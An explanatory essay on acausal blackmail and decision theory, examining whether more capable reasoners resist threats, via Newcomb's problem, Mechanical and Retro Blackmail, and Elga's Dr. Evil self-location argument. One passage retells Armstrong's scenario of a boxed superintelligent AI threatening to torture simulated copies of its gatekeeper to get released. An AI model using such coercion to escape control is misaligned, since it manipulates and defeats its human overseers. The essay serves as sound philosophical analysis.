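# Does intelligence protect against acausal threats?

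## The claim that only middling reasoners can be threatened

An acausal threat works through the victim's own reasoning about another agent and needs no message or causal contact. The victim works out that some agent exists, will exist, or may be running a simulation of her. She then works out what it wants and what it would do to people who withhold it, and she complies. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Much of the argument about it has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, since a notorious post there in 2010.

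A common view in those arguments is that only reasoners of middling intelligence are vulnerable to such threats. A mind too simple to imagine the threatener never feels the pressure. A very capable mind refuses to give in, and a threatener who can predict the refusal has no reason to threaten it. Reasoners in between can imagine the threatener well enough to be frightened, but lack what they need to refuse. If this is right, an agent becomes vulnerable as its intelligence grows, then becomes safe as it grows further.

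### A threat that nobody sends

Suppose a woman opens a shop on a street where two shops have burned down. She notices that the owners of the surviving shops all leave an envelope of money under the doormat on Fridays. Nobody has contacted her, but she starts leaving one too, because she has inferred what the gang will do if she doesn't. A less observant shopkeeper would not have paid, but a gang that burns every shop without an envelope would still burn hers. Her ignorance protects her only if the gang knows that she cannot take the hint and would rather not spend resources on burning her shop.

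The shopkeeper learned about the gang from things she saw in the street. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, an article on the 2010 post that imagined a future AI punishing those who had not helped to build it, describes a case without even that contact. Alice lives now, and Bob, a computer program, will run later. Bob's code makes him produce things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Alice has read the code. If she is also certain that Bob will run, she has a reason to leave the money before he exists.

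Bob's threat fails if he considers only what his acts will cause. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, so punishing her would leave him worse off without changing anything. Alice can see in his code that he won't punish her.

Simulation can replace reading code. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a speculative blog essay written for April Fools' Day, describes two players in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player can propose a deal just by thinking of it, because the other sees that thought in the simulation. A player can make a threat the same way, by thinking of a demand instead of an offer.

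The essay also retells a scenario by Stuart Armstrong in which a superintelligent AI, confined to a box, wants its human gatekeeper to let it out. It tells her that five minutes ago it made a million conscious simulations of her, that all of them are hearing this same speech, and that it will torture them unless she opens the box. Then it asks how likely she is to be the real one. This is a simulation-based threat, meaning a threat to harm or shut down simulated copies of the victim, who cannot tell whether she is one of them. Armstrong's AI states its threat, but the message isn't essential. A gatekeeper who could work out for herself that such an AI would make copies would have the same worry before it spoke.

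She may know every fact about the world, including that it holds one box, one human and a million copies, and still not know which of these people she is. Philosophers use the term "self-locating belief" for a belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from a belief about what the world is like. She needs a rule to assign a probability to being the human. The usual candidate is the indifference principle, under which she gives equal credence to being any of the subjects whose experience is indistinguishable from her own. On that rule, her chance of being the real gatekeeper is one in 1,000,001.

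### Newcomb's problem and the theories of choice

Whether an agent should give in to a threat of this sort depends on what counts as a good reason for acting, and decision theorists disagree about that. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to William Newcomb. A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor (an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast) that is almost always right put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

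Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can alter the contents, and taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 richer either way. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, and taking one box is strong evidence that the $1,000,000 is there. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, a one-boxer can expect *r* × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff once *r* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one.

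Functional decision theory (FDT), which Nate Soares and LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky have defended, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The forecast is in effect an earlier run of the player's procedure, which gives the same output both times, so the box is full because she is the sort of player who takes one box. People often find this spooky. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that someone with an exact duplicate far away can, as if by magic, "write on whiteboards light-years away". Soares replied, in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, that much of the oddness comes from a faulty framing.

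Updateless decision theory (UDT), which LessWrong credits to the cryptographer Wei Dai, tells an agent to follow the policy that looks best from her prior, before she learns which situation she is in. An example from Slate Star Codex shows how this differs from CDT and EDT. God tells you that He has flipped a coin. If it had landed tails, He would have given you $1,000,000, but only if He predicted that you would give Him $5 on heads. It landed heads, and He asks you for the $5. A follower of CDT or EDT keeps the money, because paying now gains nothing. A follower of UDT pays, because before the flip the policy of paying was worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50.

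Similarly, a policy of refusing blackmail can be worth having even though it leaves the agent worse off on the one occasion when the agent has to refuse.

### Where the three-band claim comes from

Nobody appears to have published the whole claim about weak, middling and strong reasoners in one place. Its parts come from separate remarks, most of them Yudkowsky's. On the weak end, he wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. On the strong end, he described in 2010 an "obvious equilibrium" in which an agent makes every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignores every attempt at acausal blackmail. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* also quotes him as writing that his decision theories "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

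The claim about middling reasoners is harder to find in print. The nearest thing is Yudkowsky's angry reply to the 2010 post, reproduced in the LessWrong article. He worries about giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail "people dumb enough to think about them in sufficient detail", and a few lines later writes that one has to be "really clever" to have a genuinely dangerous thought. Together, these remarks fit the middling reasoner fairly well. But he was complaining about people failing to keep quiet about a dangerous idea, which is different from failing to refuse a threat. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about these superintelligences knew enough to do so in sufficient detail.

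On Yudkowsky's version, every living human belongs in the weak band, and the middle band may be empty for now. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post on LessWrong, argues that the usual reasons for human immunity are inconclusive. It addresses readers who fear they have already thought about the matter too deeply to back out.

### When threatening pays

Two inequalities sit underneath the whole claim. The victim gives in when

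*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that refusing will bring the harm down on her, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of complying. (Strictly, *p* is the difference that refusing makes. If the harm is equally likely whatever she does, she has no reason to pay.) The threatener makes the threat when

*q* × *G* > *K*

where *q* is the probability that the victim complies, *G* is what the threatener gains if she does, and *K* is the expected cost of threatening. With an acausal threat nobody pays for postage, so *K* consists of the cost of modelling the victim and the cost of carrying out the punishment, weighted by how often it comes to that.

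Suppose a threatener demands $100 from a victim and threatens a harm that would cost her $10,000. She pays if she thinks the harm is more than 1 percent likely if she refuses. If making the threat costs the threatener $5, it is worthwhile only if the chance that she will pay is above 5 percent.

The three bands arise because each side's probability depends on what the other side does. A weak agent never estimates *p*, so no threat can raise *q* above zero. A middling agent estimates *p*, treats it as a fact about the world, finds that *p* × *H* is bigger than *C*, and gives in. That makes *q* high and the threat worthwhile. A strong agent also considers the threatener's inequality and asks what *q* a predictor would infer from its habits. It then adopts a refusal policy, a standing disposition not to give in to threats, so that predictors gain nothing by threatening. With *q* at zero, the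 left side of the threatener's inequality is zero, so any positive *K* deters the threatener.

The argument leaves less room for error than it seems to. If *G* is a billion times *K*, which is not an absurd ratio for a threatener with cheap computing power and a great deal to win, then the threatener breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of compliance, and an agent who refuses almost always may not refuse often enough. The victim's side has the same weakness. If *H* is large enough, a minute *p* will satisfy her inequality, though even an extreme harm has to be likely enough to do so. A commenter on the dissenting LessWrong post complained that the post neglected this requirement by considering the "utility" in expected utility but not the expectation.

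In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) formalise games in which one player can pay to simulate another. They study these games because AI agents may be open to simulation in a way that humans are not, for instance because somebody has their source code. They note that this could lower the bar for trust and cooperation. A high simulation cost discourages a threatener who has to simulate people to find one who will pay. But a threatener who skips the simulation can't tell refusers from payers, and so decides whether to threaten based on the average return. If one target in ten pays $100 and each threat costs $5, threatening everybody, including the refusers, is profitable because it brings in an average of $10 per target.

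### Four premises

The three-band claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. A victim must model the threatener before a threat can work on her.
2. Capable agents adopt a refusal policy.
3. Threateners foresee the refusal and so do not threaten.
4. The possibility of being a copy does not move capable agents.

Everybody accepts some version of the modelling premise, but they disagree about how good the model has to be. Yudkowsky thinks it has to be very good, because a threatener can bluff. A threatener would most like to make the victim believe in the punishment and give in, without ever punishing anyone. It has a reason to follow through only if the victim can tell a real threatener from a bluffing one, which takes very detailed knowledge of how the other agent decides. Two AIs that know each other well might have that knowledge, but he doubts that a human could get it at all.

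The dissenting post describes a hypothetical threatener that targets people in bulk by simulating roughly average human minds that have had the same thought. To be threatened this way, a victim might only need to belong to the right class of thinkers. This looks like the weaker position, because belonging to a class doesn't help her detect a bluff. Still, it means that the width of the weak band depends on how threateners select their targets as well as on how well the victims can think.

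The refusal premise assumes that capability comes with a particular theory of choice, but an agent can be arbitrarily intelligent and still follow CDT. Faced with a credible threat, such an agent gives in if *C* is less than *p* × *H*. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Soares and Yudkowsky, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz starts from what he calls standard lore in his field, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. His first example is blackmail. On the standard view, people may well leave a known refuser alone, and she may be better off for it, but refusing is still a mistake once the demand arrives. If that view is right, becoming more rational will not turn anyone into a refuser.

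LessWrong's article takes the opposite view, arguing that a credible advance commitment never to give in appears to be the best general response to blackmail. It argues that UDT leads naturally to this commitment because it selects policies rather than single acts. The article also acknowledges that UDT is not fully formalised, that nobody has defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, and that nobody has shown which scenarios, if any, would make such theories give in. For now, the refusal premise rests on a plausible argument about policies and on the hope that capable agents will end up with the theory that recommends refusal.

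An old exchange in a forum comment thread is more useful than most longer treatments on whether threateners will foresee a refusal and hold off. One commenter asserted that agents that accurately simulate a rational agent cannot successfully blackmail it. Another replied that this holds only if it is common knowledge that the blackmailer can simulate accurately and that it threatens only when it predicts success. There must also be no complicating third parties, such as agents who would reward the victim for being the type who gives in.

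Another commenter asked how a victim could ever be sure of all this. If you are mugged in an alley and explain that your refusal policy gives the muggers no incentive to threaten you, the commenter argued, they will most likely stab you, because they never ran the calculation. The commenter concluded that any agent that can appear irrational to a rational agent can blackmail it.

That conclusion goes a little far, since a victim could refuse even the muggers and accept the wounds. But the added conditions are right, and they make the claim depend on the threatener too. A refusal policy removes a threatener's motive only if the threatener is competent enough to predict the refusal and disciplined enough to act on that prediction, and the victim's intelligence guarantees neither.

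Stipulating that both parties are rational doesn't help either. *The Blackmail Equation*, a post about a baron who blackmails a countess, assumes that both are rational and have exchanged source code. The baron's threat works if the countess treats his decision as a fixed fact that she cannot influence, and if he correctly models her as doing so. They cannot both have the advantage of being treated as fixed. Between equally rational parties, the outcome depends on which one takes the other's choice as given, and the three-band claim simply assumes that the capable victim won't be the one who does.

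The possibility of being a copy raises a separate problem, because it can turn an acausal threat into an ordinary causal one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its forecast by running one conscious simulation of the player. She cannot tell whether she is the simulation, so she gives even odds to each possibility, and she cares only about what the real player takes home. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain of $500,000 far exceeds the expected loss of $500, so a strict follower of CDT takes one box. The dissenting post calls this a widely accepted solution and says it explains how timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, is a natural extension of CDT.

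The same reasoning works against Armstrong's gatekeeper. If she is probably a copy, then opening the box probably prevents her own torture, and she needs no exotic theory to see why that matters. She could answer that the indifference principle is wrong, or that she does not know the copies exist. She could also follow a policy of refusing whether or not she is a copy, so that the AI would gain nothing by copying her. Both the worry and these answers take some sophistication. A gatekeeper who never wonders whether she is a simulation keeps the box shut without effort, while a more capable one needs a reason to keep it shut that she would still accept if she were almost certainly a copy.

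## Blackmailing an agent whose choices can be predicted

The best-developed reason for refusing a threat comes from a problem that doesn't involve copies. In Mechanical Blackmail, a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends the victim a letter when it starts, and the blackmailer can't stop it after that. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts this victim perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what the victim should do after receiving the letter.

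### Paying and refusing under the three theories

A follower of CDT pays. The program is already running, so she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. A follower of EDT pays too, because once she knows the letter has come, "I paid" is better news than "I refused" by $999,000. The blackmailer can work this out as easily as they can, so she runs the program against both of them. Both would have been better off as people who refuse, and would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refusing.

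A follower of FDT asks what the world would look like if her decision procedure gave one answer or the other to a letter like this.

- **Pay.** The blackmailer foresees the payment and runs the program. The letter comes with probability close to 1, and the victim loses $1,000.
- **Refuse.** The blackmailer foresees the refusal and leaves the program alone. A letter would cost the victim $1,000,000, but the probability of getting one is close to 0, so she expects to lose almost nothing.

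She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who predicts this perfectly, never sends the letter. In the threatener's inequality, *q* is zero, and threatening a refuser would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the victim does use the letter as evidence, though she may seem to ignore it by reasoning this way with it in her hand. She learns from it that she is choosing her output for the situation where a letter has come. But she doesn't assume the letter would have come whatever she chose, because a blackmailer who had predicted a different answer would have acted differently. For the same reason, she takes only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

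A CDT victim believes that if she had refused, she would have lost $1,000,000. But this blackmailer never makes mistakes and only threatens people who will pay, so she is imagining that a perfect predictor got it wrong. An FDT victim also imagines something impossible, namely that a fixed mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that neither side can fault the other for imagining impossible things, and that the remaining difference is practical, since only followers of CDT get blackmail letters.

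The argument doesn't require the victim to have a reputation, a binding contract, a taste for revenge, or any prospect of meeting another blackmailer. It also holds up when she reflects on it with the letter in front of her. She has no motive to make an exception and follow CDT just for today, because an agent whose procedure allows that exception would pay, and so would attract letters.

A predictor can also exploit EDT without threatening anyone. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a stock-trading AI that assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher with its source code finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and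 it won't. An AI that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, because paying is then proof that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in a version about termites, that an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

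### How good the forecast has to be

Suppose that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she threatens a victim who will refuse, and *a* the probability that she threatens one who will pay. With *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost of complying, as before, a follower of FDT refuses when

*e* × *H* < *a* × *C*

If payers always get a letter, *a* is 1. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is then the better policy as long as *e* is below $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09 percent, at which a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The FDT victim therefore refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but this looks like a slip for 0.11 percent, because at 0.011 percent refusing would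 cost only $110 on average.

The permissible error rate depends on the ratio of the demand to the harm:

| Demand | Harm | Refusing is the better policy if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 refuser in 1,000,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 refuser in 1,000 |
| $100 million | $150 million | 2 refusers in 3 |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99 refusers in 100 |

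Refusing blackmail requires a much more accurate predictor than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where accuracy barely better than chance is enough. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is equally accurate about payers and refusers, refusing is the better policy only if she is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, because a mistaken threat costs a refuser a thousand times what paying would. The case for refusing is therefore strong when the blackmailer demands nearly as much as she could destroy, but it weakens as the threatened harm grows relative to the demand.

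The error rate stays low largely because the blackmailer also loses if the victim refuses. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she shouldn't run the program unless she is more than 99.9 percent sure of payment. A blackmailer who would lose nothing from a refusal can be much less careful.

### Blackmailers who don't forecast, or forecast badly

A blackmailer who threatens everybody is as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser, so *e* and *a* are equal and the inequality reduces to *H* < *C*. Refusing doesn't make the FDT victim less likely to be threatened, so she pays whenever paying costs less than the harm.

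A few blackmailers who threaten everyone can make an agent vulnerable to those who threaten only people they predict will pay. A commenter on Schwarz's critique of FDT pointed out that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if there is some chance that the blackmailer threatened unconditionally. If 1 percent of blackmailers threaten everyone and the other 99 percent predict perfectly, a refuser expects to lose 1 percent of $1,000,000, or $10,000. That is more than the $1,000 demand, so she should pay if she can't tell the two kinds apart. But the accurate blackmailers, who would have left a refuser alone, will then all threaten her too.

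In Mechanical Blackmail, threatening everyone is profitable only if more than 99.9 percent of people pay. If threats are cheap, far fewer people need to pay, as in the earlier example of the $5 threat. A blackmailer might also commit first, binding herself to ignore the forecast before the victim settles on refusing.

Some blackmailers make only crude forecasts of their victims' choices. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar predictor in Newcomb's problem, who might simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor can do better than chance without running or representing the player's decision procedure. On the most natural reading of FDT, the player should then treat the forecast as a statistical regularity and take both boxes, as CDT recommends. By the same reasoning, an FDT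 agent should pay a blackmailer who picks targets by nationality.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, replied to MacAskill that the link between choice and prediction may not disappear entirely. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shapes how they reason about such choices. If one of them imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the rest of that tenth choosing differently too. But Demski granted that this might not change the prediction, and he doubted that one-boxing is clearly right against such weak prediction methods. I think a link this weak would do little to protect a blackmailer's victim.

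 A blackmailer who goes by averages would hardly notice if a tenth of the Scots changed their ways.

Forecasts range in accuracy from a rule about nationalities to a full simulation, and somewhere in that range the FDT victim must switch from paying to refusing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could matter that much. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Depending on how we read the display, it computes the same sums in a different notation or computes different sums. Demski replied that CDT's advice can also flip when the causal structure changes slightly. He agreed, though, that nobody knows how to define what would be different if a procedure had a different output, and Yudkowsky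 and Soares list this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the claim that FDT refuses to pay is firmly established only for blackmailers who are near-perfect simulators, and remains a guess for many others.

### Rewriting yourself after someone has copied your code

A capable agent that follows CDT might notice its weakness and fix it. Soares and Fallenstein examine this possibility in two more problems about the stock-trading AI.

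In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher obtains the AI's source code and builds a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after release, and the AI can deactivate it by paying $100 million. The researcher is very averse to risk and releases the virus only when confident that the AI will pay. An AI that follows CDT pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus.

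If the AI foresees this before the researcher gets its code, CDT itself recommends that the AI rewrite the code so that it refuses, because this will cause the researcher, who reads the code, to leave the virus alone. So far, intelligence and the ability to rewrite itself protect the AI as well as a better decision theory would.

Retro Blackmail changes the timing. The researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher knows this, so the researcher uses the old code to predict whether the AI will do so. A follower of CDT reasons as follows:

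1. The researcher's prediction comes from the old code, and nothing the AI does now can affect it.
2. If the prediction is that the AI will turn itself into a refuser, the researcher will hold off whether or not it really does.
3. If the prediction is that it won't, the virus is coming, and an AI that can still pay loses $100 million where a committed refuser loses $150 million.

Rewriting itself never helps the AI and sometimes hurts it, so the AI stays as it is. The researcher runs the same reasoning from the old code, sees that the AI will stay a payer, and releases the virus. An AI that is sure the researcher will predict this would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten as a refuser, because that would cost it an extra $50 million.

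Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will do well in every problem of this kind that begins after the rewrite, but will keep doing badly in those that began before it. Choosing policies instead of single acts is not enough either, because an agent that still judges policies by their causal effects refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail. To avoid paying there, it has to treat the researcher's model as another instance of its own reasoning, so that if it decides to become a refuser, the model does too. Under CDT, it has no reason to start reasoning this way. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at succeeding by the standard of its own theory, and by CDT's standard this change is a loss.

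People may be less vulnerable to this kind of blackmail than programs are. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), which defends FDT-like behaviour, argues that hardly anyone has predicted a human's earlier self in enough detail for the problem to arise. Predicting a program's earlier self in that much detail takes only an old copy of its code.

A CDT agent has a causal reason to pay some acausal threats but not others. Retro Blackmail depends on a causal link from the payment to the harm, since paying deactivates the virus. If a distant threatener punishes only because of a prediction, paying causes nothing, and a CDT agent ignores the threat just as she ignores the message about the scandal. But an agent who may be inside the threatener's simulation does have such a link, as Armstrong's gatekeeper does. Self-modification under CDT doesn't help against a threatener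 with no causal contact, because nothing the agent did to make herself a refuser could have influenced it.

### Whether refusing is rational

Even if a policy of refusing keeps most blackmailers away, the victim may still be blackmailed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing sends no signal to anybody. Schwarz calls it insane not to pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received a demand, so it is irrelevant that refusers seldom receive them.

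One defender of FDT argued that if the blackmailer is infallible, someone who refuses to pay can never be in this position, so we should give the case no weight. Schwarz answered that he had stipulated a fallible blackmailer. Another defender objected that FDT would recommend paying the $1 if the blackmailer were fallible enough. This is correct, but if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, it applies only at error rates above 1 in 1,000,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000,000, a follower of FDT accepts ruin to save $1, as Schwarz said.

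A LessWrong user, dxu, argued more radically that the person reading the demand may be either the real victim or a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's forecast, and that whether she pays settles which. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems to be right if the forecast is only a set of notes on the victim's character. But if it is a conscious simulation, he can't be so sure, and dxu's argument becomes an ordinary claim about which of two people the person reading the demand might be.

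Much of the dispute is about how to measure a decision theory's success. People who pay do better than those who refuse once a demand has arrived, but Schwarz accepts that known refusers often do better among people who might receive a demand, because they receive fewer. He thinks the right test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

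Critics also point out that an environment could punish FDT itself. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) describes a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. A commenter replied that one can construct such a world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how the agent decides, though they have no formal definition of fairness. Blackmail by a predictor is fair by their informal definition, since the blackmailer cares only whether the victim pays.

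MacAskill offers a starker case than the $1 demand. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever learn what you chose. FDT recommends taking Left, even though you will burn to death. MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you are certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most.

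Demski answered that the description of the case already contains the odds. An agent who takes Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases, so complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a very good bet after losing it. By the same arithmetic as in Mechanical Blackmail, taking Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. He also proposed that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it. That is reasonable if the question is which agents to build. It helps less with the choice of the person looking at the bomb, who knows the bet was lost and can still avoid the bomb.

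MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. Paying is then the right act once the demand has come, but being disposed to refuse is still right, provided that others can tell. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reaches similar behaviour through commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her forecast, if you can. So you might make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. The paper's objection to MacAskill's version is that a disposition covers only the situations you considered when you formed it, whereas the general commitment also covers those you never thought of.

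The two sides therefore agree more about what sort of agent to be than about what to call rational. Their disagreement still matters for immunity, because a victim who believes that refusing is a mistake has a motive to override her disposition to refuse once the demand arrives. The better she is at controlling her own mind, the more easily she can do this. A blackmailer who foresees this will send the letter. A victim who accepts FDT's reasoning has no motive to override her disposition.

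### Whether capable agents will refuse

None of this shows that capable agents will adopt FDT. The theory has made some headway in academic philosophy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. But intelligent people have studied these problems for decades and still disagree, which is some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't settle them.

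Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, hypothesizes that even a superintelligent system could have lasting flaws in its decision-making that an adversary could exploit by setting up situations where it makes obviously bad choices. Such flaws could persist because they do little or no harm in the situations the system normally meets. An agent that gives in to blackmail from predictors may trade stocks, prove theorems and write software as well as one that refuses, so success at those tasks doesn't reveal the weakness or create pressure to remove it.

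Casper also gives a reason to expect this flaw. Many common methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, judge each action by the rewards that follow it. He argues that these methods teach a system to take its present situation as given and choose the best act from there, which is the reasoning that leads the CDT victim to pay. The argument is theoretical, and Casper says his broader hypothesis would be refuted by evidence that developers could rarely or never build a system with such a flaw at or above human-level ability. If he is right, a system could be far more capable than any human and still belong in the middle band.

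An agent can also refuse blackmail without any of this theory. Schwarz suggests that someone designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours could leave CDT in place and give the agent a vengeful streak. If the victim in Mechanical Blackmail would give more than $999,000 to take the blackmailer down with her, refusing has the best consequences by her own values, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. A commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. That may be a fair criticism of the proposal as decision theory, but the blackmailer needs to know only whether the victim will pay. However, the vengeful victim also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone, and loses $1,000,000 where a follower of FDT would have paid $1,000.

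## Threatening someone by copying them: Dr. Evil and the boxed AI

The victim in Mechanical Blackmail knows who she is, but a threatener who can copy people can leave a victim unsure whether she is the original or a copy. The standard case comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message telling him that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both of them are now reading the message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading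 messages.

The Force can't reach Dr. Evil on the moon, so he might reason that only his duplicate, Dup, is in danger. He doesn't care if Dup is tortured. Elga thinks he shouldn't be so sure that he is safe. Dup is reading the same words and reasoning in the same way with the same confidence, and Dup is mistaken. Dr. Evil knows that Dup is in exactly the same state as he is, so he should wonder which of them he is.

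Dr. Evil will object that he remembers his whole career, back to his childhood, but Dup remembers it too. Elga compares him with O'Leary, who is spending the night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, the memories are good evidence about Dr. Evil's past, but they don't show that the person who has them is Dr. Evil.

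### From doubt to an even split

Elga argues separately for the figure of 50 percent, since someone can be unsure without being 50 percent sure. Under his indifference principle, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it, so it describes someone's situation completely. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside.

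He defends it with three experiments on a man named Al, who knows the procedure in advance.

1. **Duplication.** While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him. The two wake in states that neither could tell apart.
2. **Toss and duplication.** The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. They make the duplicate however it lands.
3. **Coma.** They toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes. If it lands tails, the duplicate does.

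The coin in the second experiment does not affect the copying, so Al should be as confident that he is Al as he should be in the first. Elga then claims that when Al wakes in the second experiment, his credence in heads should be 10 percent, and that it should stay at 10 percent if he learns that he is Al. Elga also claims that it should stay at 10 percent if Al instead learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

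The even split follows by arithmetic. The claim about learning that he is Al implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The last claim implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a total probability of 90 percent, each gets 45 percent. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al should therefore be 50 percent confident that he is Al, the sum of 45 percent for tails and 5 percent for heads.

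Only the last claim is controversial. Elga supports it with the coma experiment, in which whoever wakes is in exactly the position the claim describes. He argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because he knew all along that somebody would wake in just this state. If Al trusted his memories, he would wake up relieved, sure that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But Al can foresee that whoever wakes would feel the same relief, even though tails is nine times as likely as heads.

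Elga's principle applies only if you believe that your own world contains other people in your state. You might be a brain in a vat, fed false experiences in a world that contains nothing else, and your life would feel just the same. But that is a different possible world from the one you think you live in, so the principle doesn't apply, and you may go on giving that possibility very little credence. Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that all of them are running a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many brains and the man believes that some of them feel just as he does, he should be confident that he is one of them.

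To frighten a reasoner who follows the indifference principle, a threatener therefore has to convince her that the copies exist, not just point out that she might be a simulation.

### How many copies it takes

If the Force makes *N* duplicates, *N* + 1 people are reading the message. Each should give equal credence to being any one of them, so each should have a credence of *N*/(*N* + 1) in being a duplicate. This credence is one half with one duplicate and about 0.999999 with a million.

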